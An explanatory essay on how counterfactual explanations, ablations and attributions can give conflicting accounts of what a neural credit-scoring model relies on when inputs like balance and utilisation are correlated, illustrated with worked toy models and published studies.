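# Do counterfactual and ablation explanations show what a neural scoring model relies on when its inputs are correlated?

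## Scoring models, correlated inputs and what it means to rely on an input

Credit scoring turns a person's financial record into a number that estimates the risk of lending to them. A lender compares the number with a cutoff and approves or denies the application. For decades the number came from a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Some lenders and credit bureaus (which collect borrowing histories) now compute it with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that a computer fits to the records of past borrowers.

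People cannot tell from a network's weights why it gave a particular score, so they usually use a separate method to explain it. A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly changed version of the record that would have received a different decision. An ablation removes or replaces one input (a field of the record) and measures how much the score changes. An attribution assigns each input a number for its share in the score. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant aged 55, for whom an attribution might put the contribution of age to the rejection at 40 percent, while a counterfactual might be that the bank would have approved anyone aged 50 or younger.

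All of these seem to answer the question of what the model relied on. That question matters in practice because US lenders have a legal duty to tell people the main reasons for a denial. But credit inputs tend to be correlated, and when they are, "relied on" has several meanings that can give opposite answers about the same model and the same person.

### From a record to a decision

A record x is a list of values x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each input. The scoring model is a function f that turns x into a number. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), f(x) is the estimated log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the borrower defaults. A 10 percent risk gives a score of −2.20, and a 20 percent risk gives −1.39. The lender declines the application when f(x) is above a cutoff c. The paper's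 model is a collection of decision trees, but the same set-up applies to a neural network.

The older tool, the scorecard, assigns points to each variable and sums them, as the FDIC's guidance for US bank examiners, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), describes. Commercial scorecards are mostly secret, but for the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), its staff built a complete one from about 200,000 anonymous credit records and published every point value. In the table for people with several accounts and no serious blemish on file, owing 91.7 percent or more of the available revolving credit lowers the score by 172 points compared with owing almost nothing. An average account age of two years lowers it by 65 points compared with the best band, and four or five credit inquiries lower it by 16. These differences give the reasons for a low score, and their sizes give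 the order.

Each unit in a neural network's first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. The next layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and a final weighted sum gives f(x). Because the functions are nonlinear, ten extra points of utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) may raise the score a good deal in one file and hardly at all in another. In *Explainable AI in practice*, slides on a network developed by the credit bureau Equifax, Miller (2020) contrasts scorecards, which attach a fixed number of points to each band of a variable, with flexible models, which yield a range of responses for the same band.

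Equifax's remedy is to constrain the network to be monotonic, so that the score can move in only one direction as an input rises. According to Equifax's *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring*, the company sells a score called One Score that works this way. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), a paper about the same technology, reports that the constrained networks gave logical reasons in every case tried, while unconstrained models gave reasons that would mislead the consumer. That finding favours Equifax's own product, but the basic point is sound, because advice to a consumer can quickly stop making sense if more debt sometimes improves the score. The constraint determines the direction of each input's effect, but not how the network divides the effect between two inputs that carry much the same information.

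### Why credit inputs overlap

Some of the overlap is arithmetic. Utilisation is balance divided by limit, so any two of the three fields determine the third. Sudjianto and Burakov keep them together as one block because replacing one field alone would produce a record that no applicant could have. An error in one field can also distort another. The FDIC warns that if a bank fails to report a credit limit, a scoring model may substitute the highest balance ever drawn on the account, which can inflate the utilisation ratio and lower the score.

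Delinquency counts overlap by definition. An account 90 days past due has already been 30 and 60 days past due, so the number of accounts that have reached 90 days can't exceed the number that have reached 60, which can't exceed the number that have reached 30. A single run of missed payments can raise all three counts.

Other inputs are correlated because they measure the same behavior at different times. *Hide&Seek* (2026) runs tests on a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, in which bill and payment amounts for consecutive months are highly correlated. Inputs can also be correlated because one causes another. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose network takes five yes-or-no inputs, including high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. High expenses without a high income can cause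 negative cashflow, so these inputs do not vary independently.

Financial trouble also affects many parts of a credit file at once. Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of this overlap in a simulation where they knew the true default risk. They used the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times as common a characteristic is among defaulters as among non-defaulters. Taken alone, utilisation below 20 percent had a weight of −1.71, a strongly favourable sign. Given the rest of the record, the applicant's revolving credit (balance, limit and utilisation together) added on average only −0.49 for people in that band with long credit histories and −0.12 for those with short ones. Delinquencies and inquiries can already provide much of the information about financial stress that low utilisation provides. The exact figures depend on relationships that Sudjianto and Burakov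 built into the simulation, but such overlap is hard to avoid in a real credit file.

Correlated inputs make it hard to identify separate reasons for a score even when the scorecard is readable. The Federal Reserve's table for clean files deducts points for overall utilisation and deducts more for each additional account drawn to over half its limit. A person with 95 percent utilisation and three such accounts loses 172 points for the first and 50 for the second. The points show how the score was calculated, but not whether these deductions reflect one reason or two.

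### Four meanings of "the model relies on this input"

**Functional dependence** means that changing an input while the others stay fixed can change the score. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, state that it is absent exactly when, for every fixed setting of the other inputs, the output is the same for all values of the input. Functional dependence is a property of the function alone, so it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed among borrowers.

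**Informational dependence** means that knowing an input helps to predict the score, whether or not the model reads that input. It depends on the population as much as on the function. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Knowing someone's body mass index still helps to predict the model's output, because heavier people tend to have larger waists.

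Chen and colleagues call explanations built on the first idea "true to the model" and those built on the second "true to the data", and they argue that the choice between them should depend on the explanation's purpose. A denied applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation that is true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease may prefer one that is true to the data, since the particular model is only a means of studying the disease.

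A different test is **loss of accuracy on retraining**, which measures how much worse the model predicts when it is rebuilt without the input. The Federal Reserve did this while constructing its scorecards. It dropped a characteristic if restoring it improved the separation between good and bad payers by no more than 0.75 percent, then re-estimated the model, and ended with 19 characteristics out of 312. This is a sensible way to build a compact model, but it can be badly misleading about a model already in use. Sudjianto and Burakov give the extreme case of two duplicate indicators of the same delinquency. Dropping either one loses no information, because the other remains, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that delinquency is irrelevant, even though the model in use might put all of its weight on one of them.

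Finally, an input may **account for the gap** between this applicant and an approved one. The gap is f(x) − f(r), where r is the approved applicant's record, called the reference record, and the task is to divide the gap among the inputs. This comes closest to what a rejected applicant is asking, but the answer depends on the choice of r. One of the applicants Sudjianto and Burakov simulated had a recent serious delinquency and 53 percent utilisation. They first compared him with 50 people drawn at random from those who had narrowly passed. Delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, and revolving credit contributed −0.07, slightly in his favour. They then kept the same applicant and model but compared him with the 50 narrow passes whose records the model treated as most similar to his. All of these people also had delinquencies, and their utilisation averaged 27 percent. In this comparison,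 revolving credit contributed 1.14 and delinquency 0.61.

The authors picked that case because the shift was unusually large. Across their simulated denials, though, changing the comparison group altered the leading factor for 32 percent of applicants.

### Faithfulness as the truth of a claim

Faithfulness is the degree to which what an explanation claims about the model's behaviour is true. Checking it therefore requires a definite claim, a point that much of the technical literature skips over. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the usual forms of explanation do not supply one. A list of important inputs might mean that the model's score depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it without the rest. Attribution numbers might predict how the score would move if each input changed,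 or they might only rank the inputs. Published faithfulness scores test different readings, so two of them can rank the same two explanations differently.

Functional dependence is the only sense of reliance that concerns the model alone. It is enough to settle whether a model relies on an input at all, but it does little to rank inputs, because a typical network responds at least slightly to nearly all of them. Ranking them requires deciding how large a change in each input to consider and which records to start from. A natural choice is the spread of values among real borrowers, or the distance to an approved applicant, but the ranking then depends on the population or the reference record as well as the model.

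### Two models that nearly agree

A small example illustrates the four meanings. Let x₁ be balance and x₂ utilisation, both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The two are jointly normal with correlation 0.9, which is below 1 because credit limits differ between people. Higher scores mean higher risk, and the lender denies anyone who scores above 2.

- Model A scores x₁ + x₂.
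- Model B scores 2x₁ and never reads utilisation.

The variance of A's score is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and that of B's is 4. Their covariance is 2 × (1 + 0.9) = 3.8, so their correlation is 3.8 / √(3.8 × 4), or 0.975. With the cutoff at 2, their decisions differ for only about 4 applicants in 100, so a lender who saw only the outputs could easily mistake one for the other.

The applicant has the record (1.5, 1.5): balance and utilisation both well above average. Both models give a score of 3, and both lead to a denial. (The scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 4 from the scores and from the cutoff would turn them into plausible log-odds, with denials starting at a default risk of about 12 percent, and would change nothing else.)

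How far does each model rely on utilisation?

| Meaning of reliance | Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | Change in score per unit of utilisation, balance fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Informational dependence | Expected score of a person with utilisation 1.5 and unknown balance (population average: 0) | 2.85 | 2.70 |
| Loss on retraining | Share of the score's variance that the best model using balance alone fails to reproduce | 5% | 0% |
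| Accounting for the gap | Part of the 3 points between the applicant and an average person, (0, 0), due to utilisation | 1.5 | 0 |

The retraining row treats each model's own score as the thing to predict, in place of actual defaults, so that the arithmetic stays simple.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that high utilisation contributed to the denial. If this means that the score functionally depends on utilisation, or that utilisation accounts for part of the gap between the applicant and an average borrower, it is true of model A and false of model B. If it means only that utilisation is informative about the score, it is true of both models, to almost the same degree. A lender who judged by retraining would conclude that utilisation barely matters to model A, even though it accounts for half of the applicant's distance from the average. Monotonicity does not distinguish the models,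 because neither score ever falls when balance or utilisation rises.

Both models are linear so that a reader can check every number by hand. In a linear model, a one-unit change in utilisation has the same effect on every applicant's score. A neural network adds curvature, so the step from high to very high utilisation may change the score more than the step from low to moderate, and interactions, so the effect of utilisation may depend on the balance. Functional dependence, a single number in the table, would then differ for each applicant, and the part of the gap due to utilisation could depend on whether balance or utilisation changes first.

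## What a counterfactual explanation says about the model

The applicant at (1.5, 1.5) scores 3 under both models, against a cutoff of 2. The lender could explain the denial to him with a counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave such explanations the form that much later work follows. In their example, a person is told that he was refused a loan because his income was £30,000, and that he would have got it with an income of £45,000. In general, the explanation is that the model gave a certain score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have given another score if those inputs had taken other stated values and everything else had stayed the same.

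### Searching for the nearest record

To find such a record, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and search over its inputs for the changed record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is a candidate record, y′ is the score to reach and d measures the distance between the two records. The first term penalises the gap between the candidate's score and y′, and the second penalises the candidate's distance from x. The computer finds the x′ with the lowest total penalty, raises the weight λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

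For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 count for little in an input that varies by tens of thousands. A sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most inputs where they are, which keeps the explanation short.

Anyone who can run the model can test the resulting statement by entering the changed record and seeing whether the decision changes. The lender doesn't have to disclose the model's weights or other customers' data, so the risk to trade secrets is small. The applicant doesn't have to understand a network either. Even the toy network in the paper has 941 weights, too many to explain usefully to a borrower.

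Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and change the next one. A counterfactual can help with all three. For example, an applicant who is told that earning £45,000 would have changed the decision, and who already earns that much, can contest it because he has found an error in his file.

The search also supports one firm conclusion about functional dependence. If x′ really is the nearest record with the required score, then every input that changed matters to the model, because undoing a pointless change would have produced a nearer record. (The search can get stuck short of the nearest record, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points.)

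An input that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still matter a great deal to the model. They show this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They list counterfactuals for five students, two Black and three white. When the search could use only the two recorded values for race, it changed race for both Black students and for none of the white students. A white student who saw only his own explanation would not learn from it that the model uses race.

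### Several true answers

Under model A, the applicant reaches the cutoff if his balance falls by 1, if his utilisation falls by 1, or if both fall by 0.5. All three statements are true, and the three changes are the same size under the suggested distance, because the two inputs have the same spread and the distance depends only on the total reduction. The random starting point would determine which statement he receives.

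A different distance or slightly different data can break the tie while the model stays the same. If the distance adds up squared changes, the even split has a distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and either single change has a distance of 1, so the lender would name both inputs. If balances vary slightly more than utilisation in the lender's data, changing balance alone gives the smallest original distance, so the lender would name only balance.

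The choice of distance can substantially change the explanation, as the law school network shows. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. Raw squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4, while the distance they recommend left the grade average unchanged and gave an exam score of 34. For another student, the raw distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

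Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, ran the same kind of search on 5,000 applications for home equity credit lines. Their four models were all 71 to 74 percent accurate, but the average counterfactual changed 1.5 inputs for the boosted trees and 8.9 for the neural network. Some of that gap may come from the search, which probably works better on some models than on others. Giving the inputs different weights in the distance measure also cut the average for logistic regression from 4.9 to 4.0, without any change to the model. They had dropped highly correlated inputs beforehand, so these figures come from a relatively easy case.

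In *PermuteAttack*, a paper on credit scorecards, Hashemi and Fathi (2020) describe two counterfactuals as contradictory when one changes input A and the other leaves A alone and changes B.

Under model A, each change is enough by itself, so both statements can be true. They contradict each other only if the applicant takes "lower your balance" to mean "your utilisation is fine".

### When either of two defects is enough

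For some denials, by contrast, there may be no single input whose change would reverse the decision, as Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*. This happens when a record has two defects and either one is enough for a denial.

A third model, C, behaves this way. Its score is twice the larger of balance and utilisation, which a small neural network can compute exactly. The applicant again scores 3. If either his balance or his utilisation fell to zero, the other would still give him a 3. Someone who set one input at a time to zero would see no change in the score and might conclude that the model uses neither.

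| Smallest fall that reaches the cutoff | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance alone | 1 | 0.5 | None is enough |
| Utilisation alone | 1 | None is enough | None is enough |
| Both by the same amount | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

A search over both inputs does find a counterfactual for model C, the record (1, 1), but that record scores exactly 2 under all three models. A lender could therefore truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved him with balance and utilisation both 0.5 lower, whether its model weighs the two equally, ignores utilisation, or treats either one as grounds for denial. Model B has a nearer counterfactual, in which only the balance changes, but the applicant can't know that. A single counterfactual gives the model's decision at only one point on the other side of the cutoff, and very different models can produce the same decision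 there.

To handle double defects, Bertossi and colleagues look for the smallest set of other inputs that one could change first, without reversing the denial, so that changing the input in question would then reverse it. If that set has k members, the input's responsibility is 1/(1 + k). In their example, a 30-year-old applicant would still be denied if she had no recent credit inquiries, but at 35 she would get the loan if she had none. The inquiries have a responsibility of 1/2 because one other input, her age, has to change first. Balance and utilisation each have a responsibility of 1 under model A and 1/2 under model C. Under model B, balance has a responsibility of 1 and utilisation has 0.

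This measure separates the three models, but it can give a feature the highest score because of one unusual case. Bertossi and colleagues imagine a bank that finds a past customer who got the loan and was identical to the applicant except that she was born in Luxembourg. Changing the applicant's birthplace to Luxembourg would then reverse the decision, yet nearly everyone else with the same record and a different birthplace was also refused. Their final score therefore averages over the values that people in the population actually have.

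### Records that nobody has

Changing balance alone can also produce an unlikely record when inputs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, people whose utilisation is 1.5 have an average balance of 1.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Only about 1 in 40 of them has a balance of 0.5 or less. The record (0.5, 1.5) also implies a lower credit limit than the applicant's, so the change does not keep everything else about the customer the same.

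The counterfactual is still true of the function, but it may not show how the model treats real borrowers, because the network had little or no data to learn from in such regions. Wachter and colleagues recognise this danger. Their search is essentially the method researchers use to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to see, which apparently works by moving the image slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that whether the changed record is possible matters at least as much as whether it is close to the original.

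One remedy is to make correlated inputs change together, which Rasouli and Yu (2021) call coherency in *CARE*. Their example is a census record of a 35-year-old divorced woman in sales, whom a model places in the lower income class. The simplest counterfactual changes only her capital gain, to $7,688. When they also require the record to resemble real ones, the counterfactual makes her a married executive and lists her as a husband, but leaves her sex as female. When they add coherency, it changes her sex to male.

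The last record is more plausible, but sex was changed to match "husband", so the change is no evidence that the model uses sex. Similarly, a coherent counterfactual for model B would lower utilisation along with balance, although the model never reads utilisation. The lender can insist on the smallest change, which guarantees that every changed input affects the score but may produce an unrealistic record. Insisting on a realistic record removes that guarantee.

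### Recourse and causal models

An applicant who wants to act on the explanation has a related problem, because changing one input in real life often changes others. Suppose each unit he takes off his balance also takes 0.9 off his utilisation. Under model A, each unit then lowers his score by 1.9, so he needs to reduce his balance by 1/1.9, or about 0.53. In the counterfactual that changed balance alone, the reduction was 1, nearly twice as much.

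Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) base a general argument on this in *Algorithmic Recourse*. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this world save 30 percent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach the threshold.

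They propose to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and a leftover term for everything else about the person. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the leftover term from the applicant's record. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so his is $2,500.
2. Set the variable he acts on to its new value, here a salary of $85,000.
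3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. His balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the lender's total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the inputs that a counterfactual changes will, in general, produce the record it describes only if those inputs don't affect other inputs. These side effects can also work against the person acting. In their example, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill on a model's recommendation, but the lower temperature there cancels the benefit.

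The right equations depend on the action as well as the input. Suppose a person has two cards, each with a $5,000 limit and a $2,500 balance, so his utilisation is 50 percent. Paying one off halves his total balance. His utilisation also halves if he keeps that card open, but stays at 50 percent if he closes it. We can't tell which will happen from the correlation between balance and utilisation across borrowers.

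Arithmetic supplies the equations in that case, but they are usually unknown. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action affects other inputs, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations. Their proof uses two causal models that would produce identical data, even in a randomised experiment. But if the first variable had been different for one particular person, one model gives zero for a third variable and the other gives the largest possible value. Checking which is right would require observing the same person under both values of the first variable.

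They offer two methods with weaker guarantees instead. One averages over many plausible sets of equations to find an action that will probably work, and the other uses the average effect on similar people. Both need a diagram of which variables affect which. In *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (2021), von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues allow for hidden common causes and calculate a range for the expected effect, but they still need the diagram and have to know which variables the hidden causes affect. According to *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), such diagrams are rarely available in practice.

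Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They considered them too hard to build and explain, and unnecessary for finding errors in a file, since an error in one field usually does not affect the others. A missing credit limit can also distort utilisation, but their defence is fair for someone checking their data. It does not help someone deciding what to do.

A counterfactual that gives the applicant better advice may also reveal less about the model. If utilisation changes by 0.9 for each unit change in balance, the applicant needs to lower his balance by 0.53 under model A, 0.50 under model B and 0.56 under model C. The advice is almost identical, although the three models use utilisation in completely different ways.

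### What the lender has to assume

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that lenders make, often without noticing, when they expect such explanations to be useful.

The first is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean finding a better job or waiting for a raise. If the model also uses length of employment, a new job resets it, and the applicant may be rejected even with the recommended income. Waiting for a raise lengthens his employment, so a smaller increase might be enough. The risk is greater when the explanation omits length of employment because it did not need to change, since the applicant then has no reason to avoid resetting it.

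Lenders also assume that the spread of the data is a fair way to compare inputs. Measured this way, an extra year in a job might count as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at a competitor. The two could then recommend different changes to the same person, and neither scale is based on how hard the changes are for him.

The third assumption is that the loan can be considered apart from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in their current one to improve a credit score.

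Finally, lenders assume that the model is stable and monotonic and that its outcomes are binary. A lender may retrain the model before the applicant has finished making the change. If the model scores people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, an applicant who stays in a job to raise his score may overshoot that range. And an applicant who learns how to get a loan may find that it has a high interest rate, with no indication of what a cheaper loan would require.

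Most of these are problems with the advice, and a counterfactual can have all of them and still be true of the model. The choice of which counterfactual to report is a more serious problem for faithfulness. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender who highlights whatever is easiest to change may hide that a decision depended largely on something the person cannot change, such as race. Under model A, the lender can name either balance or utilisation without saying anything false.

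Giving the applicant several counterfactuals would help, but it would undermine the secrecy that made counterfactuals attractive to lenders. If a model is linear and has two inputs, two different records exactly on the cutoff determine the whole line between approval and denial. Real models are harder to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect that enough varied explanations would eventually reveal them too.

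### From counterfactuals to attributions

Some researchers turn a set of counterfactuals into an attribution by counting how often each input changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows when this count matches a Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all the orders in which inputs can be added.

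Counterfactuals and Shapley values have to be adjusted before they can be compared. For each counterfactual, one point is split equally among the inputs it changes. The Shapley calculation starts from the counterfactual record, puts the applicant's own values back one at a time, and credits the input that restores the original decision.

They prove that the results are equal if every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that undoing any one or more of its changes restores the original decision. This is because the first input changed back gets all the credit. Each of the c changed inputs goes first in the same share of orders, so each receives 1/c.

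Without that condition, the two can differ widely. In one of their examples, the model uses four of six inputs, and the counterfactual changes those four and one that the model does not use. Counting gives each of the five changed inputs a share of 1/5. The Shapley calculation gives the most influential input 7/12 and the unused one zero. The two also differ for model B at the record (1, 1). Counting gives balance and utilisation 1/2 each, but restoring utilisation to its original value leaves the approval in place, so its Shapley share is zero.

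Albini and colleagues also tested tree-based models on three datasets, two of them about credit. They ranked the inputs by counting how often the counterfactuals changed each one, then removed unnecessary changes to make the counterfactuals maximally sparse and ranked the inputs again. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03, which is almost no relation, to 0.77. Counting is therefore a poor guide to what a model uses unless the unnecessary changes are removed first.

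Even after trimming, the lender still has to choose among counterfactuals. All three of the applicant's counterfactuals under model A are already maximally sparse, and balance receives all, half or none of the credit depending on which one the lender starts from.

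## Removing one input at a time when inputs overlap

An ablation avoids the choice among counterfactuals. It removes one input, records how far the score falls, and restores that input before removing the next. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has some factor with a case that lacks it. They show that 26 published explanation methods depend on the idea.

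However, a network can't run with an input missing. Its first layer multiplies every input by a weight, so some number has to fill the gap. Every ablation therefore replaces the input with another value, and different replacements can give very different drops.

Covert and colleagues describe each explanation method by how it removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. The behaviour may be one person's score or the model's error over a dataset. The simplest summary is how much that behaviour changes when the method removes a single input. When inputs are correlated, most of the problems come from how the method removes them.

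### What fills the gap

Let x_S be the applicant's values for the inputs we keep, and X_R the removed input. The drop is f(x) minus the score after removal, and that score has four common definitions.

| Replacement | Score after removal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value r, such as zero or the mean | f(x_S, r) | What would the model score with r in this field and the rest unchanged? |
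| Values drawn from all borrowers (marginal replacement) | Average of f(x_S, X_R) | What would it score, on average, with a random borrower's value in this field? |
| Values drawn from borrowers who share the remaining inputs (conditional replacement) | Average of f(x_S, X_R), given X_S = x_S | What score should we expect if we did not know this field? |
| None: a new model f_S, trained on the remaining inputs | f_S(x_S) | What would a model that never had this field predict? |

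A fixed value is the easiest replacement to compute, but its meaning depends on how the lender codes the data. Zero utilisation in raw units means the borrower owes nothing on their cards, while zero in standardised units means they have average utilisation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For the same man and model, a baseline of zero gives gender an effect of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1. Using the mean removes this dependence, but it replaces the man's gender with a value halfway between male and female, which nobody in the data has.

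Analysts usually do marginal replacement by permutation. They shuffle one column, so that each person receives someone else's value, and measure how much the model's error rises. Testing an input by retraining the model without it is usually called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO (a covariate is an input).

Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement because it is the only one of these rules consistent with the axioms of probability when the removed input is treated as unknown. That is a good reason to use it for measuring information, but a weaker one for finding out how a particular function uses its inputs, since the function always receives a value for every field.

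### Four replacements and one applicant

The applicant at (1.5, 1.5) scores 3 under all three models from the earlier examples. Model A adds balance and utilisation, model B doubles the balance and ignores utilisation, and model C doubles whichever is larger. The table shows how much his score drops when one input is removed.

| Replacement | A: balance | A: utilisation | B: balance | B: utilisation | C: either one |
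|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Retraining | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.22 |

The conditional figures follow from the expected scores given earlier for a person with a utilisation of 1.5 and an unknown balance, which are 2.85 under model A and 2.70 under model B. The figures for model C are negative because some people with this utilisation have an even higher balance than the applicant, and model C counts only the larger of the two values, so his expected score rises slightly if his balance is unknown.

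Retraining matches conditional replacement here because the new model is trained to reproduce the old model's score. If it minimises squared error, its best prediction from utilisation alone is the average score of people with that utilisation, which is the conditional figure. Lenders would normally retrain on actual defaults instead. The new model may then differ from the old one in ways other than lacking the input, and the drop reflects all of these differences.

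Under model B, the value for utilisation is zero in every row, because replacing only an input that the model does not use can't change the score. Under conditional replacement, however, such an input can affect the expected score when other inputs are missing too. With both inputs removed, model B's expected score is 0, and restoring only utilisation raises it to 2.70. Methods that average over many sets of missing inputs, such as conditional Shapley values, can therefore give credit to an input that the model does not use.

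The same tenfold gap between replacements appears in error over the whole population. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show that, for linear models with squared error, shuffling an input with coefficient β raises the average error by 2β² times the input's variance. Dropping the input and retraining raises the error by β² times only the part of its variance that the other inputs can't predict. In model A, where each coefficient is 1, that part is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so shuffling either input raises the error by 2 and dropping either raises it by 0.19. A harmless factor of two in this gap arises because shuffling replaces a value with another noisy value, while retraining replaces it with the best prediction. The rest comes from the correlation.

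*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds the same contrast between the two kinds of importance but does not argue that either is better. For the applicant, though, the choice determines whether utilisation is credited with 1.5 points or 0.15.

### When overlapping inputs seem not to matter

Under conditional replacement, the two drops for model A add up to 0.30, but removing both inputs together produces a drop of the full 3. The other 2.70 comes from information that balance and utilisation share, which the remaining input still supplies when only one is removed.

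The extreme case is the pair of duplicate delinquency indicators that Sudjianto and Burakov describe. Suppose x₁ = x₂ for every borrower, and remove x₁ by conditional replacement. Every borrower with the applicant's x₂ also has the applicant's x₁, so the replacement equals the original value and the score doesn't change. This holds for any function f, including one that puts all its weight on x₁. The same is true of x₂, so both indicators get a drop of zero even if delinquency alone caused the denial.

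Sudjianto and Burakov prove the corresponding result for information about default. Once x₂ is known, the additional evidence from x₁ is

log [ p(x₁ given default and x₂) / p(x₁ given no default and x₂) ]

Because x₂ determines x₁, both probabilities equal 1, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. The evidence from x₂ once x₁ is known is also 0. But together the two fields carry all the evidence from the delinquency, which may be large.

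They also prove that the separate values can add up to more than the effect of removing the inputs together. Suppose two yes-or-no fields are independent, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the risk of default is 20 percent when they differ and 5 percent when they match. Someone who knows only one field, or neither, can't tell whether they differ, so the best estimate is the average, 12.5 percent. For an applicant whose fields differ, removing either field or both lowers the estimated log-odds from −1.39 to −1.95, a drop of 0.56. The two separate drops add up to 1.12, twice the drop from removing both.

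The effects of removing inputs one at a time may add up to much less or much more than the score. This difference is not a reliable test for overlap. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that its sign depends on whether the record as a whole is favourable, and on how overlap and interaction combine when there are several inputs.

Mean replacement has a related weakness even when inputs are uncorrelated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, point out that ablating an input can produce a small change if other inputs can substitute for it, or a large one if it works only in combination with others. The inputs in Model C are alternatives, so each gets a drop of zero. If a model doubled the smaller of the two inputs instead, setting either to its mean would remove all 3 points, and the drops would add up to 6.

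### Records that the network has never learned from

Mean replacement clearly separates models A and B, and it would reveal which of two duplicate indicators a network uses, but it relies on records that borrowers rarely or never have. Setting the applicant's balance to the mean produces the record (0, 1.5). The difference between balance and utilisation has a standard deviation of √0.2, about 0.45, so this gap of 1.5 is 3.35 standard deviations. Only about 8 in 10,000 applicants have balance and utilisation that far apart in either direction.

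After permutation shuffles one column, about 29 percent of the records have a gap of at least 1.5. Models A and B are simple formulas, so their output for these records is as clear as for any others, but a trained network has to extrapolate from more typical records.

Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between inputs affects permutation importance. They simulated an outcome from ten inputs with known coefficients. Five of the coefficients were 1, and the others were 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees), neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models on 2,000 records, and repeated this 50 times. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every kind of model. When two of the inputs with a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks gave rankings that placed those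 two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for linear models stayed correct.

In a second experiment, the outcome depended on x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 forests on 200 records each and mapped their average predictions. The predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, but on both inputs in the empty corners, where one input is high and the other is low. A tree predicts by averaging the training records that fall in the same region as the new one. In an empty corner, the nearest records may match on x₁ or on x₂, and different trees use different ones. Networks differed in that their predictions varied much more from one trained network to the next in the empty corners, which could also inflate the importance of an input.

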